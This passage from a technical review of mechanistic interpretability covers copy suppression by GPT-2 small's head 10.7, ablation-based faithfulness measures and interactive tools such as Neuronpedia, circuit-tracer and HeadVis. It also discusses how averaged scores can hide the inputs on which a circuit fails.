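Here $W_E$ holds the model's initial vector for each token, and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, which in GPT-2 small helps represent which token is present. $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix, and $W_U$ converts the head's output into logits. This gives a square table with a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists how the logit of every token would change if the head attended only to "love". If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for "love" in that column should be among the lowest.

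It was among the ten lowest for 84.70% of tokens. By chance this would happen for about 0.02% of them. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their". These may not need suppressing, because one occurrence of "the" is little help in predicting whether it will come next, so copying it in earlier layers would not be useful.

The attention side uses a similar table:

$$W_U \, W_{QK} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

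Each row now stands for a token that the model is predicting, and its entries show how much attention each possible earlier token would draw. In 95.72% of rows, the predicted token itself drew the most attention.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might just be matching identical tokens, as duplicate token heads do. To test this, the researchers replaced the predicted token in the calculation with the token actually at the current position. The match became much weaker, which supports the claim that the head responds to predictions.

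Checking the weights avoids the problem seen with BERT's neurons because it requires no dataset. It also covers tokens that a sample of text might never include. However, it shows what a head would do if its input contained only one token. In layer 10, the residual stream at "love" also carries whatever the ten earlier layers have added about the rest of the sentence.

The output-side result also held on real text. The researchers took pairs of tokens in OpenWebText where the head gave more than 10% of its attention from one to the other. In 78.24% of them, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most, close to the 84.70% found from the weights. In about half of these successes, the head suppressed some other token even more, and in 90% of those cases that token was closely related to the attended one. In a passage about "private prisons", for instance, the head attended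 to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". The head evidently suppresses related forms of a word too, so the description "lowers the score of a token that has already appeared" is slightly too narrow.

Later work applied the same idea to whole models. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, computed output tables for every head in six language models and looked for 20 relations, such as copying a name or turning a country into its capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, where the head's top outputs for the first token include the second. To find suppression, they looked at the lowest outputs instead.

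Elhelo and Geva then compared the scores with the heads' outputs on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names but only 0.36 for turning a word into its last letter. The last-letter correlation was 0.67 when they made each head attend only to the word itself, so context apparently changes what some heads do. The scores also identified heads that affect performance. Pythia 12B's accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24% when they removed the high-scoring heads, but stayed at 100% when they removed random ones.

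Their method recovered the name movers and negative name movers of GPT-2 small from the weights alone. It also found other functions in each of these heads, which complicates the idea that a head has a single role. But a function found in the weights may rarely operate on real text, and we can't tell how often it does from the output table alone.

### Deleting everything except the mechanism

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by reversing the usual ablation. They kept the part of the head's output that their explanation covers, deleted the rest, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

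The head's output at a given token is an attention-weighted sum of vectors from the earlier tokens, and the researchers restricted this sum in two ways. They kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly to come next, and replaced the others with their average. From each of these vectors, they kept only the component along the direction for that token's own logit, and only if it lowered the logit. In "All's fair in love and", the restricted output contains almost only the component from "love" that lowers the logit for "love".

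They compared the result with mean-ablating the head altogether. In both cases they changed only the head's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the final logits, and left alone what later layers read from it. Most of the benefit lies there. Removing the direct effect raised the model's loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while removing the effects through later layers raised it by 0.0016. The measure is

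$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

$\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under mean ablation of the head, averaged over the corpus. $\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the same average for the copy suppression-preserving ablation, which keeps only the mechanism. If $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ were 0.100 and $\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ were 0.023, the explanation would account for 77% of the head's effect. A score of 100% would mean that nothing outside the mechanism affected the output.

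The mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect. This figure is a ratio of two averages, so tokens where the head has a large effect count for more than tokens where it has almost none. The researchers also sorted the tokens into 100 equal groups by how much mean ablation changed the predictions. In the group with the largest changes, the mechanism explained 88.1% of the effect, so it must explain somewhat less than 76.9% across the other 99 groups combined.

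This test is much broader than the one that produced the 87% figure for the IOI circuit, because it uses ordinary web text and counts changes to every token in the vocabulary. But the 76.9% describes only one head, whose removal barely changes the model's loss, while the IOI figure describes a whole behaviour.

### How much to read into 76.9%

Head 10.7's score should be compared with other heads' scores, not with zero. McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablation to every head in the last three layers, along with a looser version that also kept components that raise a token's logit. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. Most heads in GPT-2 small are not thought to suppress copying, so part of the score probably reflects how much the ablation lets through for any head. The researchers acknowledged this and were working on a stricter version.

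The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers replaced KL divergence with the average change in loss, the mechanism explained 82%. When they used the absolute change in loss, so that improvements and deteriorations could not cancel, it explained only 45%. Head 10.7 makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improves, so much of its effect can cancel in the average. The researchers also point out that KL divergence barely changes when the probability of a very unlikely token changes, even if that token is correct and the change affects the loss. Their ablation discards such changes because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts strongly. The KL score therefore describes the head's effect on the model's main predictions better than its full effect on the loss.

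The largest gap concerns attention. The ablation limits which tokens the head may use but keeps the model's real attention weights for those tokens, so it doesn't test whether the explanation predicts how strongly the head will act. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to compute the attention from their explanation, using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. They left the head's outputs unrestricted, which should have made the task easier.

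| What the experiment kept of head 10.7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Real attention, but only to strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Real attention everywhere, but only the push against the attended token | 81.1% |
| Both of these restrictions | 76.9% |
| Attention computed from the predictions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a strength fitted to each token | 61% |

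The explanation is therefore good at identifying which tokens the head acts on but bad at predicting how much it affects them. Fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised the score to 61%, but these fitted values describe the head's behaviour without explaining it. Of 6,000 cases, 57 still had a KL divergence of at least 0.1, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers think the head was suppressing copies here too and that their approximation missed it. This is plausible because names are often repeated, but they did not test it directly.

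Tests of the idealised inputs gave similar results. On text where the head was most useful, the two tokens it attended to most received an average attention weight of 0.21. When the researchers reduced each of those tokens' vectors to the clean version from the weight analysis, the median weight fell by 0.09. Similarly, part of the current position's vector affects the head but does not correspond to the predicted token's logit, and the researchers do not know what that part represents. They say they cannot explain precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is.

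*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages a head's attention over a corpus for each pair of token types to establish how the head usually attends. The difference between this average and the head's attention in a particular sentence shows how much of that attention depends on context. A table of these averages could help separate tokens that head 10.7 tends to suppress regardless of context from those it suppresses only in certain passages.

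### Negative heads on narrow tasks

Copy suppression explains head 10.7's strange behavior on IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" has already appeared, so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. It would do the same with any copied prediction. On IOI the copied word is always the correct answer, so suppressing it always hurts the model's performance.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the two negative heads received from the name movers with the name movers' output on the three-name sentences. The heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Their preference for "Mary" had therefore come almost entirely from the name movers.

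The same mechanism accounts for part of the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated all three name movers, which they had put down to backup heads. When nothing is promoting "Mary", the negative heads also stop pushing it down, and this raises the logit difference. To divide up the recovery, McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A component's share is

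$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads had a combined share of 39%. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers stop.

Induction heads, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), continue repeated sequences. After "Barack Obama" and a later "Barack", they raise the score of "Obama". Another puzzle was that some heads do the opposite and lower it. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these anti-induction heads were responding to the induction heads' predictions. They measured how much heads from several model families lowered the score of the right answer in IOI and in repeated strings of random tokens. Among heads that lowered it in both, the two measurements were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the largest effect in GPT-2 small on each.

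Random strings contain no people or grammar, so whatever drives the head on them can't be specific to IOI. As with BERT's neurons, a label based on either dataset alone would have been too narrow.

### Facts, falsehoods and the reproducibility study

Researchers had also found head 10.7 in work on how models handle false statements. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" or recall "English". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the logit of the false answer more than any other heads, with average outputs of −1.13 and −1.05. These heads may help the model resist falsehoods, but the effect could also be copy suppression, because the false answer is a word that the model is about to copy.

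Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, which also reproduces the earlier findings. They scaled up the two heads' attention to the answer stated in the prompt and counted how often the model gave the true answer. When the prompts contained false statements, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts with normal attention and on 5,274 with that attention multiplied by ten. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had no such effect.

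Then they replaced the false statements with true ones. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening their attention should not have reduced accuracy. But the model's share of correct answers fell steadily, to below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. The heads suppressed "English" when the word had just appeared in the prompt. This favours copy suppression as the explanation, although ten times the normal attention is well outside the heads' usual range.

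The study also revised the estimate of how much the heads contribute to factual answers. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name already contained the right answer, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. At ten times the normal attention, the model answered 71% of these prompts correctly. It answered only 23% of the other prompts correctly, and in 45% of them it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing the false answer helped mainly when another part of the prompt supplied the right one.

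The effect persisted when the wording changed. Campregher and colleagues rewrote the two sentences with openings such as "Consider" or "Many people know", which gave nine combinations of structures. Multiplying the normal attention by five increased the number of true answers in all nine. The size of the increase varied a lot. The number rose from 10 to 2,990 in one combination and from 2,186 to 7,651 in another.

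The effects also varied with subject matter. The researchers grouped prompts by the kind of answer required, such as a place, a language or an organisation. The two heads in GPT-2 small worked against the stated falsehood in every group, but by different amounts. Some heads in Pythia-6.9B changed direction between groups. Head 24.5 supported the false answer for some kinds of question and the true answer for others. Its average effect was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have dismissed it.

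Effects cannot cancel in this way in the 76.9% figure for head 10.7, because KL divergence is never negative. But this is a single figure for all topics, and the mechanism could explain more of the head's behaviour on some topics than on others. The domain results cover only two models and a few kinds of answer, and Campregher and colleagues say that testing whether larger models really have more specialised heads would require several sizes of the same model.

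### Where such heads come from, and larger models

McDougall and colleagues did not establish why GPT-2 small learned to suppress copies. One of their suggestions is that early heads learn to copy indiscriminately, because many words become more likely once they have appeared, and later heads learn to correct this. Another is that suppression keeps the model from being overconfident, which resembles the speculation about hedging in the original IOI work. Head 10.7 does reduce overconfidence, while most heads increase it, but that could be a side effect of the suppression.

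Training records from other models give some support to the idea of correction. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on IOI at many points in training. Early on, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts, worse than guessing, because a group of heads was copying the repeated name. The head that later did most to suppress this name was giving it less than 1% of its attention. They put that head's final weights into the early model and did the same in two larger Pythia models, which recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought. Copying therefore developed before suppression in these models, at least on this task.

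There is less evidence that the explanation of head 10.7 applies to other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention part of the weight analysis on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among its three most negative heads on IOI. They found weaker examples in Pythia. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, some heads suppressed copying on ordinary text, but each had a much smaller effect. On IOI, the Llama models did not have separate groups of positive and negative heads. The researchers did not work out the mechanism in any of these models as they had for GPT-2 small.

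They suspect that larger models spread the work over more heads. In a related case, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds that when models list several answers to a question, attention in later layers lowers the scores of answers already given. If many heads share such a job, explaining each one separately may miss it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components that can span several heads, and finds that the attention components usually do. Head 10.7 may have suited a corpus-wide explanation partly because so much of one behaviour happened to be concentrated in it.

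## Interactive tools that let readers check a claim

The copy suppression paper's table of examples has three rows, and head 10.7 helps the model in all three. Readers who want to know what the head does in other text, such as a recipe or a football report, can trust the averages or rerun the experiments, which requires programming. In a footnote, McDougall and colleagues recommend a web application that makes it easier for anyone to look at the head on other text.

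Interactive tools let readers choose the input, so they see cases that nobody selected for publication. Readers can also look for counterexamples and share links to them. Some tools only display stored results, while others run the model on new text or change its components. Checking a claim about what causes an answer requires a tool of the second kind.

### The copy suppression application

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing describe two main parts of the application in *All's Fair in Love and Love*. One of them, Browse Examples, shows passages from OpenWebText token by token. For each token, it shows how the model's loss and top predictions change without head 10.7, which earlier tokens the head attends to most, and which tokens' scores the head raises or lowers most. In the passage about Adobe passwords, for example, a reader can look at the token just before "passwords", where the head should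 be suppressing "Adobe".

The other part lets readers query the head's weights. The reader chooses a token and sees which earlier tokens the head would attend to if the model were predicting the chosen token, or which tokens the head would suppress if it attended to the chosen token. Function words such as "the" are probably exceptions, but the failure is milder than it looks. For 98.86% of the vocabulary, the token is at least among the 5% that the head would suppress most, though this is a loose standard because 5% of 50,000 tokens is 2,500.

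The application also covers suppression heads in Pythia and in a version of GPT-2 that Stanford researchers trained. McDougall and colleagues suggest using these to find out why such heads form during training.

They also relied on the application during the project. They would write a version of the ablation that keeps only copy suppression, run it on OpenWebText, and browse the results for places where the head was clearly suppressing a copy but the ablation missed it. Then they worked out why and changed the ablation. This is how they noticed that the head also suppresses related forms of a word.

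This correction came from looking at individual cases, but the researchers looked only for missed cases that resembled copy suppression and stopped when the ablation captured all of them. They would not have counted a passage where the head was doing something unrelated as a miss. The 76.9% figure partly accounts for such passages because it compares the ablation with the head's whole direct effect.

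Browsing also did not reveal their biggest mistake. For a long time they believed that the head determined where to attend by reading the direction for the predicted token, and all the experiments they had run seemed to support this. They discovered the mistake only when they restricted the head's input to those directions and its performance dropped sharply. They advise other researchers to think of experiments that could disprove an idea as early as possible.

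### A check that a reader could make

The most direct check repeats the published count. A reader picks passages at random, collects 50 tokens where removing the head raises the loss a lot, and marks each against the same three conditions (prediction, attention and suppression). If 80% meet all three, as in the original sample, the reader should expect about 10 failures in 50, and would see 16 or more only about 3% of the time. Sixteen failures would therefore be a reason to doubt the figure. (The match is rough, because the original sample came from the 5% of tokens where the head helped most, and the reader has to guess where that cutoff lies.)

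A better check uses tokens that the original count left out, where removing the head *lowers* the loss. If the explanation is right, most of these should be places where the copied word was correct, such as when the text does repeat "Adobe" but the head has lowered that word's score. The three conditions should hold here too. If the head often attended to words that the model was not predicting, or raised the scores of the words it attended to, copy suppression would seem to describe only the cases where the head helps. The 76.9% average includes these tokens, but there is no separate figure for them.

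A single odd token would be weak evidence against the claim, which is about an average and leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained. The reader should decide beforehand whether "prison" counts as a match for "prisons". Otherwise they may be tempted to accept near misses when the count is going well and reject them when it isn't.

### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

Researchers published browsers of this kind for image networks before anyone found the IOI circuit. In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron in the significant layers of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). According to InfoQ (2020), the site showed synthetic images that activate each unit, the photographs that activate it most, and plots of its response to families of artificial images. Those plots resemble the tests with drawn curves in the curve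 detector study, part of a series on circuits in the online journal Distill. Some of the same people worked on both.

In OpenAI's example, a researcher claims that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds this car detector from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. Other people should be able to open the pages for those three neurons and judge the claim for themselves. A link also shows which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher means. OpenAI noted that computing the images could take hundreds of hours on specialised chips, which prevented people without access to those chips from producing them.

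A reader could check half of that claim by browsing the photographs, which would show whether the first neuron responds to cars and the other two to wheels and windows. They would not show whether the network builds the car neuron from the other two, because the photographs would look the same even if the wheel neuron had no effect on the car neuron. OpenAI reports that Microscope cut the time to examine a neuron from minutes to seconds, and credits this with the discovery of an unexpected group of neurons called high-low frequency detectors. The contributor notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and Olah, 2021) also record work on adding CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on images and their captions, to Microscope's collection.

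The nearest equivalent to Microscope for language models is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin started in 2023. It hosts neurons and sparse autoencoder features from many groups. Each has a page showing its top-activating passages, the output tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Readers can also test new text on the page, which they could not do with Microscope's stored images. A reader who doubts the label "days of the week" can type a sentence that starts with "Thursday" and see whether the neuron activates. Huang and colleagues had to build this test for their audit, but Neuronpedia lets readers run it one sentence at a time.

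Neuronpedia was in active use in late 2026. In November it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Its models range from GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M to recent open models such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the wording of their explanations or by running a passage through a model to see which ones respond. They can also export the data or fetch it through an API.

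A search on this scale can easily find features that only seem to fit. If it covers a million features, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of responding to all five of a user's sentences for some unrelated reason, about 100 features will do so, and the top result may look like a discovery. Users can guard against this by testing the feature on sentences they didn't use in the search. The site also has a button that opens a random feature, and pressing it twenty times probably gives a fairer idea of how readable features are than any page of highlights.

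### Attribution graphs

A feature's page shows when the feature is active, but not what the model does with it. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic's researchers in 2025, describes a method for connecting features into attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that led to the model's output on one prompt. That May, Anthropic released a library for making these graphs on open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain how the library works in *circuit-tracer*.

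The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out, using a small number of features:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's input, $z$ is the list of feature activations, most of them zero, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the predicted output. The function $f$ removes negative values. In some versions, a transcoder also predicts part of the output of every later MLP. The library then runs the prompt and freezes the attention patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its residual stream. With those fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens and from earlier features. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph, and the library can calculate it exactly.

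The library does this for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. The full graph is too dense to read, so the user sets how much of the total influence to keep and the library removes the rest. Clicking a feature shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the examples that activate it most. The user labels features and groups similar ones, ending up with a diagram of perhaps a dozen labelled boxes. The web address stores the labels and groups, so another reader can open the same circuit.

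Two parts of this procedure limit what a graph can explain. Whatever the transcoder fails to predict enters the graph as an error node, which nobody can interpret. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may miss the important steps. The frozen attention patterns are a larger problem for claims like copy suppression. On "All's fair in love and", the graph would not explain why head 10.7 attends to "love", which is most of what needs explaining. Researchers have started to add features for attention, and Neuronpedia hosts one such project from Fudan University.

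A graph's feature labels can also be wrong, even when its edges are accurate. Users name features mainly from their top-activating examples, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how best to evaluate such names.

In August 2025 Neuronpedia added steering, which lets users test a graph by strengthening or weakening chosen features while the model runs. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrates it on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital. Weakening the features labelled "capital" changed the answer to "Texas". Weakening the "Texas" features changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento".

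Lin calls the first two results strong evidence but not proof, which seems fair for this prompt. A model that was just breaking down would be unlikely to name the capital of a different state. But the user chooses which features to group and how strongly to change them, and can keep trying until the expected word appears. A harder test would be to choose the "capital" group and its strength on the Dallas prompt, then use the same settings on prompts about Miami, Chicago and Seattle. The answers should be Florida, Illinois and Washington. If the model still named capitals, the group would be specific to Dallas or its label would be wrong.

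### A quarter of the prompts

The Anthropic researchers found it hard to quantify how often their graphs were useful, but estimated that they were for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They state that their published examples are ones where the method worked, so the case studies are a selected sample. At that rate, a reader who sees twelve good graphs would be seeing only the successes from about 48 attempts.

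The figure is the share of prompts that left the researchers satisfied, not the share of graphs that are correct, since a satisfying graph can still be wrong. An unsatisfying graph is little evidence about the model, because the cause may be error nodes or frozen attention. The researchers also chose the prompts, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary text. It does show that readers can't treat the published cases as typical. If the method works best where MLP features do most of the computation, a collection of successes will make models look as if they compute mostly through MLP features.

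Selection gets easier once anyone can make a graph in a minute. Suppose the same one-in-four rate holds for an outside user who tries five versions of a prompt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one graph looks convincing is

$$1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$$

A user who makes several graphs and shares only the best will usually have a good one to share. Reporting the number of attempts would mostly correct for this selection. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) partly avoided the problem by including graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed, and so could not have chosen for the quality of the explanation. It invited others to study them.

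### Typing in new sentences

HeadVis, a browser for attention heads that Anthropic released in May 2026, comes with the best worked examples of using a tool to correct an explanation. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) built it because heads often behave differently on ordinary text than on the narrow tasks where researchers find them. They tried it on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5.

Earlier research had described one of these heads as measuring line width, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. Using HeadVis, researchers found that it also attends between the pieces of a long word that the model splits into several tokens, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours also formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the head's internal activations. They treat such plots only as a source of ideas, since activations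 can look separate on a plot without the separation affecting where the head attends.

The top examples and an analysis of the features involved both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put each year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Browsing top examples could not have revealed this limit, because years that the head does not attend strongly to don't appear among them. To find it, the researchers needed a list of inputs chosen without regard to how the head responded.

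A second head attended mostly between places, people and teams, in no obvious pattern. In one passage it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known as a Net. The researchers typed in sentences and found that the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did. The head seemed to attend to whatever did not belong. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% if a city were picked at random.

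The explanation looked nearly perfect on templated sentences. But when the researchers went back to ordinary text with the pattern in mind, many examples did not fit it or were hard to judge, and some had nothing to do with places. They concluded that they had found part of what the head does with places, a much weaker claim than a reader would infer from the 98% alone.

They followed up one of the puzzling examples, in which the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. For 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast in particular, or about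 that passage, must account for much of the original effect. No display of attention between words would have shown any of this, because the information about Zambia was not visible in the word "a".

Interactive tools could not settle what a third head does. Researchers had found it selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it has a single, more general function, which is to find the content that the model is about to repeat. They are not sure, because they lack a description precise enough to check against every example in the dataset. Nearly anything they see will fit a vaguer description.

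The open release does not include the box for typing in new sentences, the feature that changed the explanation of the second head. The public can browse all the heads of Gemma 3 1B and some of those in Haiku 3.5. Gemma's weights are public, so a programmer can run new sentences through it with other software. Outsiders don't have the weights of Haiku 3.5, so they can look at the head but cannot repeat the experiment.

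### What each tool allows

The table compares the tools by what a user can do with them. A dash means that the developers do not describe the function.

| Tool | Browse stored examples | Enter new text | Change components | Get data for a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope (2020) | Photographs and synthetic images | – | – | Images free to reuse |
| Copy suppression application (2023) | OpenWebText passages | Single tokens, for the weights | Compare results with and without the head | – |
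| Neuronpedia (since 2023) | Passages for each feature | Yes | Steering | Exports and a programming interface |
| circuit-tracer (2025) | Top examples for each feature | Yes, one prompt per graph | Set any feature to any value | The full graph as a table of numbers |
| HeadVis, open release (2026) | Passages for each head | No | – | Users can compute it for their own models |

Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer and HeadVis all saw new releases or updates in 2026. Among the smaller tools, a University of Virginia page runs GPT-2 small in the user's browser. The user types a sentence, hides one of its words from the model and sees how the predictions change. Hiding "love" in "All's fair in love and" would show which predictions depend on that word, but this measures the word's effect on the whole model and cannot isolate head 10.7. Another smaller tool, *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized*, by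 Parhar, shows where every head attends. The site numbers the blocks from one, so layer 10 is its Block 11.

The last column of the table matters most for checking whether a finding holds across inputs. A person can look at perhaps a hundred examples before losing patience, which is too few to rule out rare failures. With the data, a reader can draw thousands of cases at random, or from every level of activation, and count the failures. Circuit-tracer provides complete data for each graph, but each graph is a separate diagram, so a user with a thousand of them has to work out how to combine them. Prompts may also have to be short. When Neuronpedia added graphs for the model Qwen3-4B in 2025, it restricted prompts to 64 tokens, about two or three sentences.

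### Do the tools improve anyone's judgement?

Most of the people who recommend these tools built them. McDougall and colleagues think their application made them much more productive, but add that others' experience may differ. Luger and colleagues encourage anyone who studies attention to spend a few hours with HeadVis on an open model. These are experts' reports about getting ideas faster, so they aren't evidence of whether an outsider who uses a tool becomes better at telling a true explanation from a false one.

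An experiment could test whether an interactive tool helps readers spot wrong explanations. Researchers would give some readers the paper's figures and others the tool, show both groups explanations of, say, 40 attention heads, half of them deliberately wrong, and compare how often each group identified the wrong ones. In the studies of image networks, people learned little about causes from extreme examples, so browsing top-activating passages could make readers more confident without making them more accurate. A polished page can also make a poor label more convincing.

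Open tools plausibly make false claims easier to catch because anyone can look, and there are documented corrections. HeadVis showed that two published descriptions of heads were too narrow, and testing every year in turn showed that a new description was too broad. But in both cases, the people who found the problem had built the tool, understood the model well and could run any input. An outsider who can only browse stored passages has less to work with. OpenAI hoped that strangers would use Microscope to scrutinise each other's claims, but corrections by a tool's developers are only indirect evidence that strangers do this.

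An interactive tool also has to stay online for readers to check a claim with it. A paper remains readable for decades, but a web application needs somebody to pay for a server and update the code. If the copy suppression application disappeared, a reader could still repeat the analysis, because GPT-2 small and OpenWebText are both public, but would have to write code to do it. Some designs are less likely to stop working. HeadVis can show results that its developers computed in advance, without a live model behind the page, and the Virginia page needs only a download of about 210 megabytes. However, precomputed results don't let readers try new inputs, which is the main reason to prefer an interactive tool to a figure.

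## What an average score hides: the inputs where a circuit fails

A faithfulness score is nearly always an average over prompts, so it may not show a failure that a reader can find by typing a sentence into an interactive tool. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 on each of 100 prompts, while a circuit's is 3.5 on 90 of them and −1.5 on the other ten. The circuit's average is also 3, so its faithfulness is 100%, even though it gives the wrong answer a higher logit on ten of the prompts. If those ten are the only prompts that mention a necklace, the circuit fails on every prompt that mentions one.

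The average hides the failures in this example because the other 90 prompts overshoot. With a measure like KL divergence, errors can't cancel, but a large number of good prompts can still hide a few bad ones. If the KL divergence is 0.05 on 98 prompts and 5 on the remaining two, the average is about 0.15, the same as if every prompt had a slight mismatch.

### Averages over mixed inputs

An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes the general problem. Suppose ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 2 on one dataset and does nothing on another. On an equal mixture of the two, the average drop is 1, and a researcher who looks only at the mixture will conclude that the component matters for the whole task. The note reports a real example, a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for IOI. The feature was involved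 only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and not when it came second, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues made one for each of 40 datasets of two-option questions, where one option expresses the behaviour and the other does not. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the logit difference between the options changed. The slope of the logit difference against strength shows how well the vector works, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away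 from the behaviour.

In several datasets, almost half of the individual questions had a negative slope, meaning the response fell as the vector got stronger. The average can still be positive. If 55% of questions have a slope of 1 and 45% have a slope of −0.5, the average is about 0.33. On a dataset about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the vector got stronger, but the response to a significant fraction of the questions fell.

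Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced each dataset by randomising whether the desired answer was A or B, but many vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter varied by dataset. In some datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

The evidence for steering vectors, like the evidence for circuits, is usually the average effect of an intervention. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but acknowledges that this is only a partial remedy. High variance can have many causes, and removing the prompts that raise it would mean choosing the data to fit the result.

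### A thousand prompts crossed with a thousand others

Researchers can also look directly at the worst scores, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They tested the IOI circuit and two others from the literature, the greater-than and docstring circuits. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer without MLPs, completes a Python function's documentation with the name of the next parameter to describe.

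For each task, they sampled 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they resample-ablated every edge outside the circuit and computed the KL divergence between the model's normal output and the circuit's. The left half of the table shows these results, and the right half shows a second run in which they paired the prompts as the original datasets do.

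| Circuit | Mixed pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Original pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of about one in two million.

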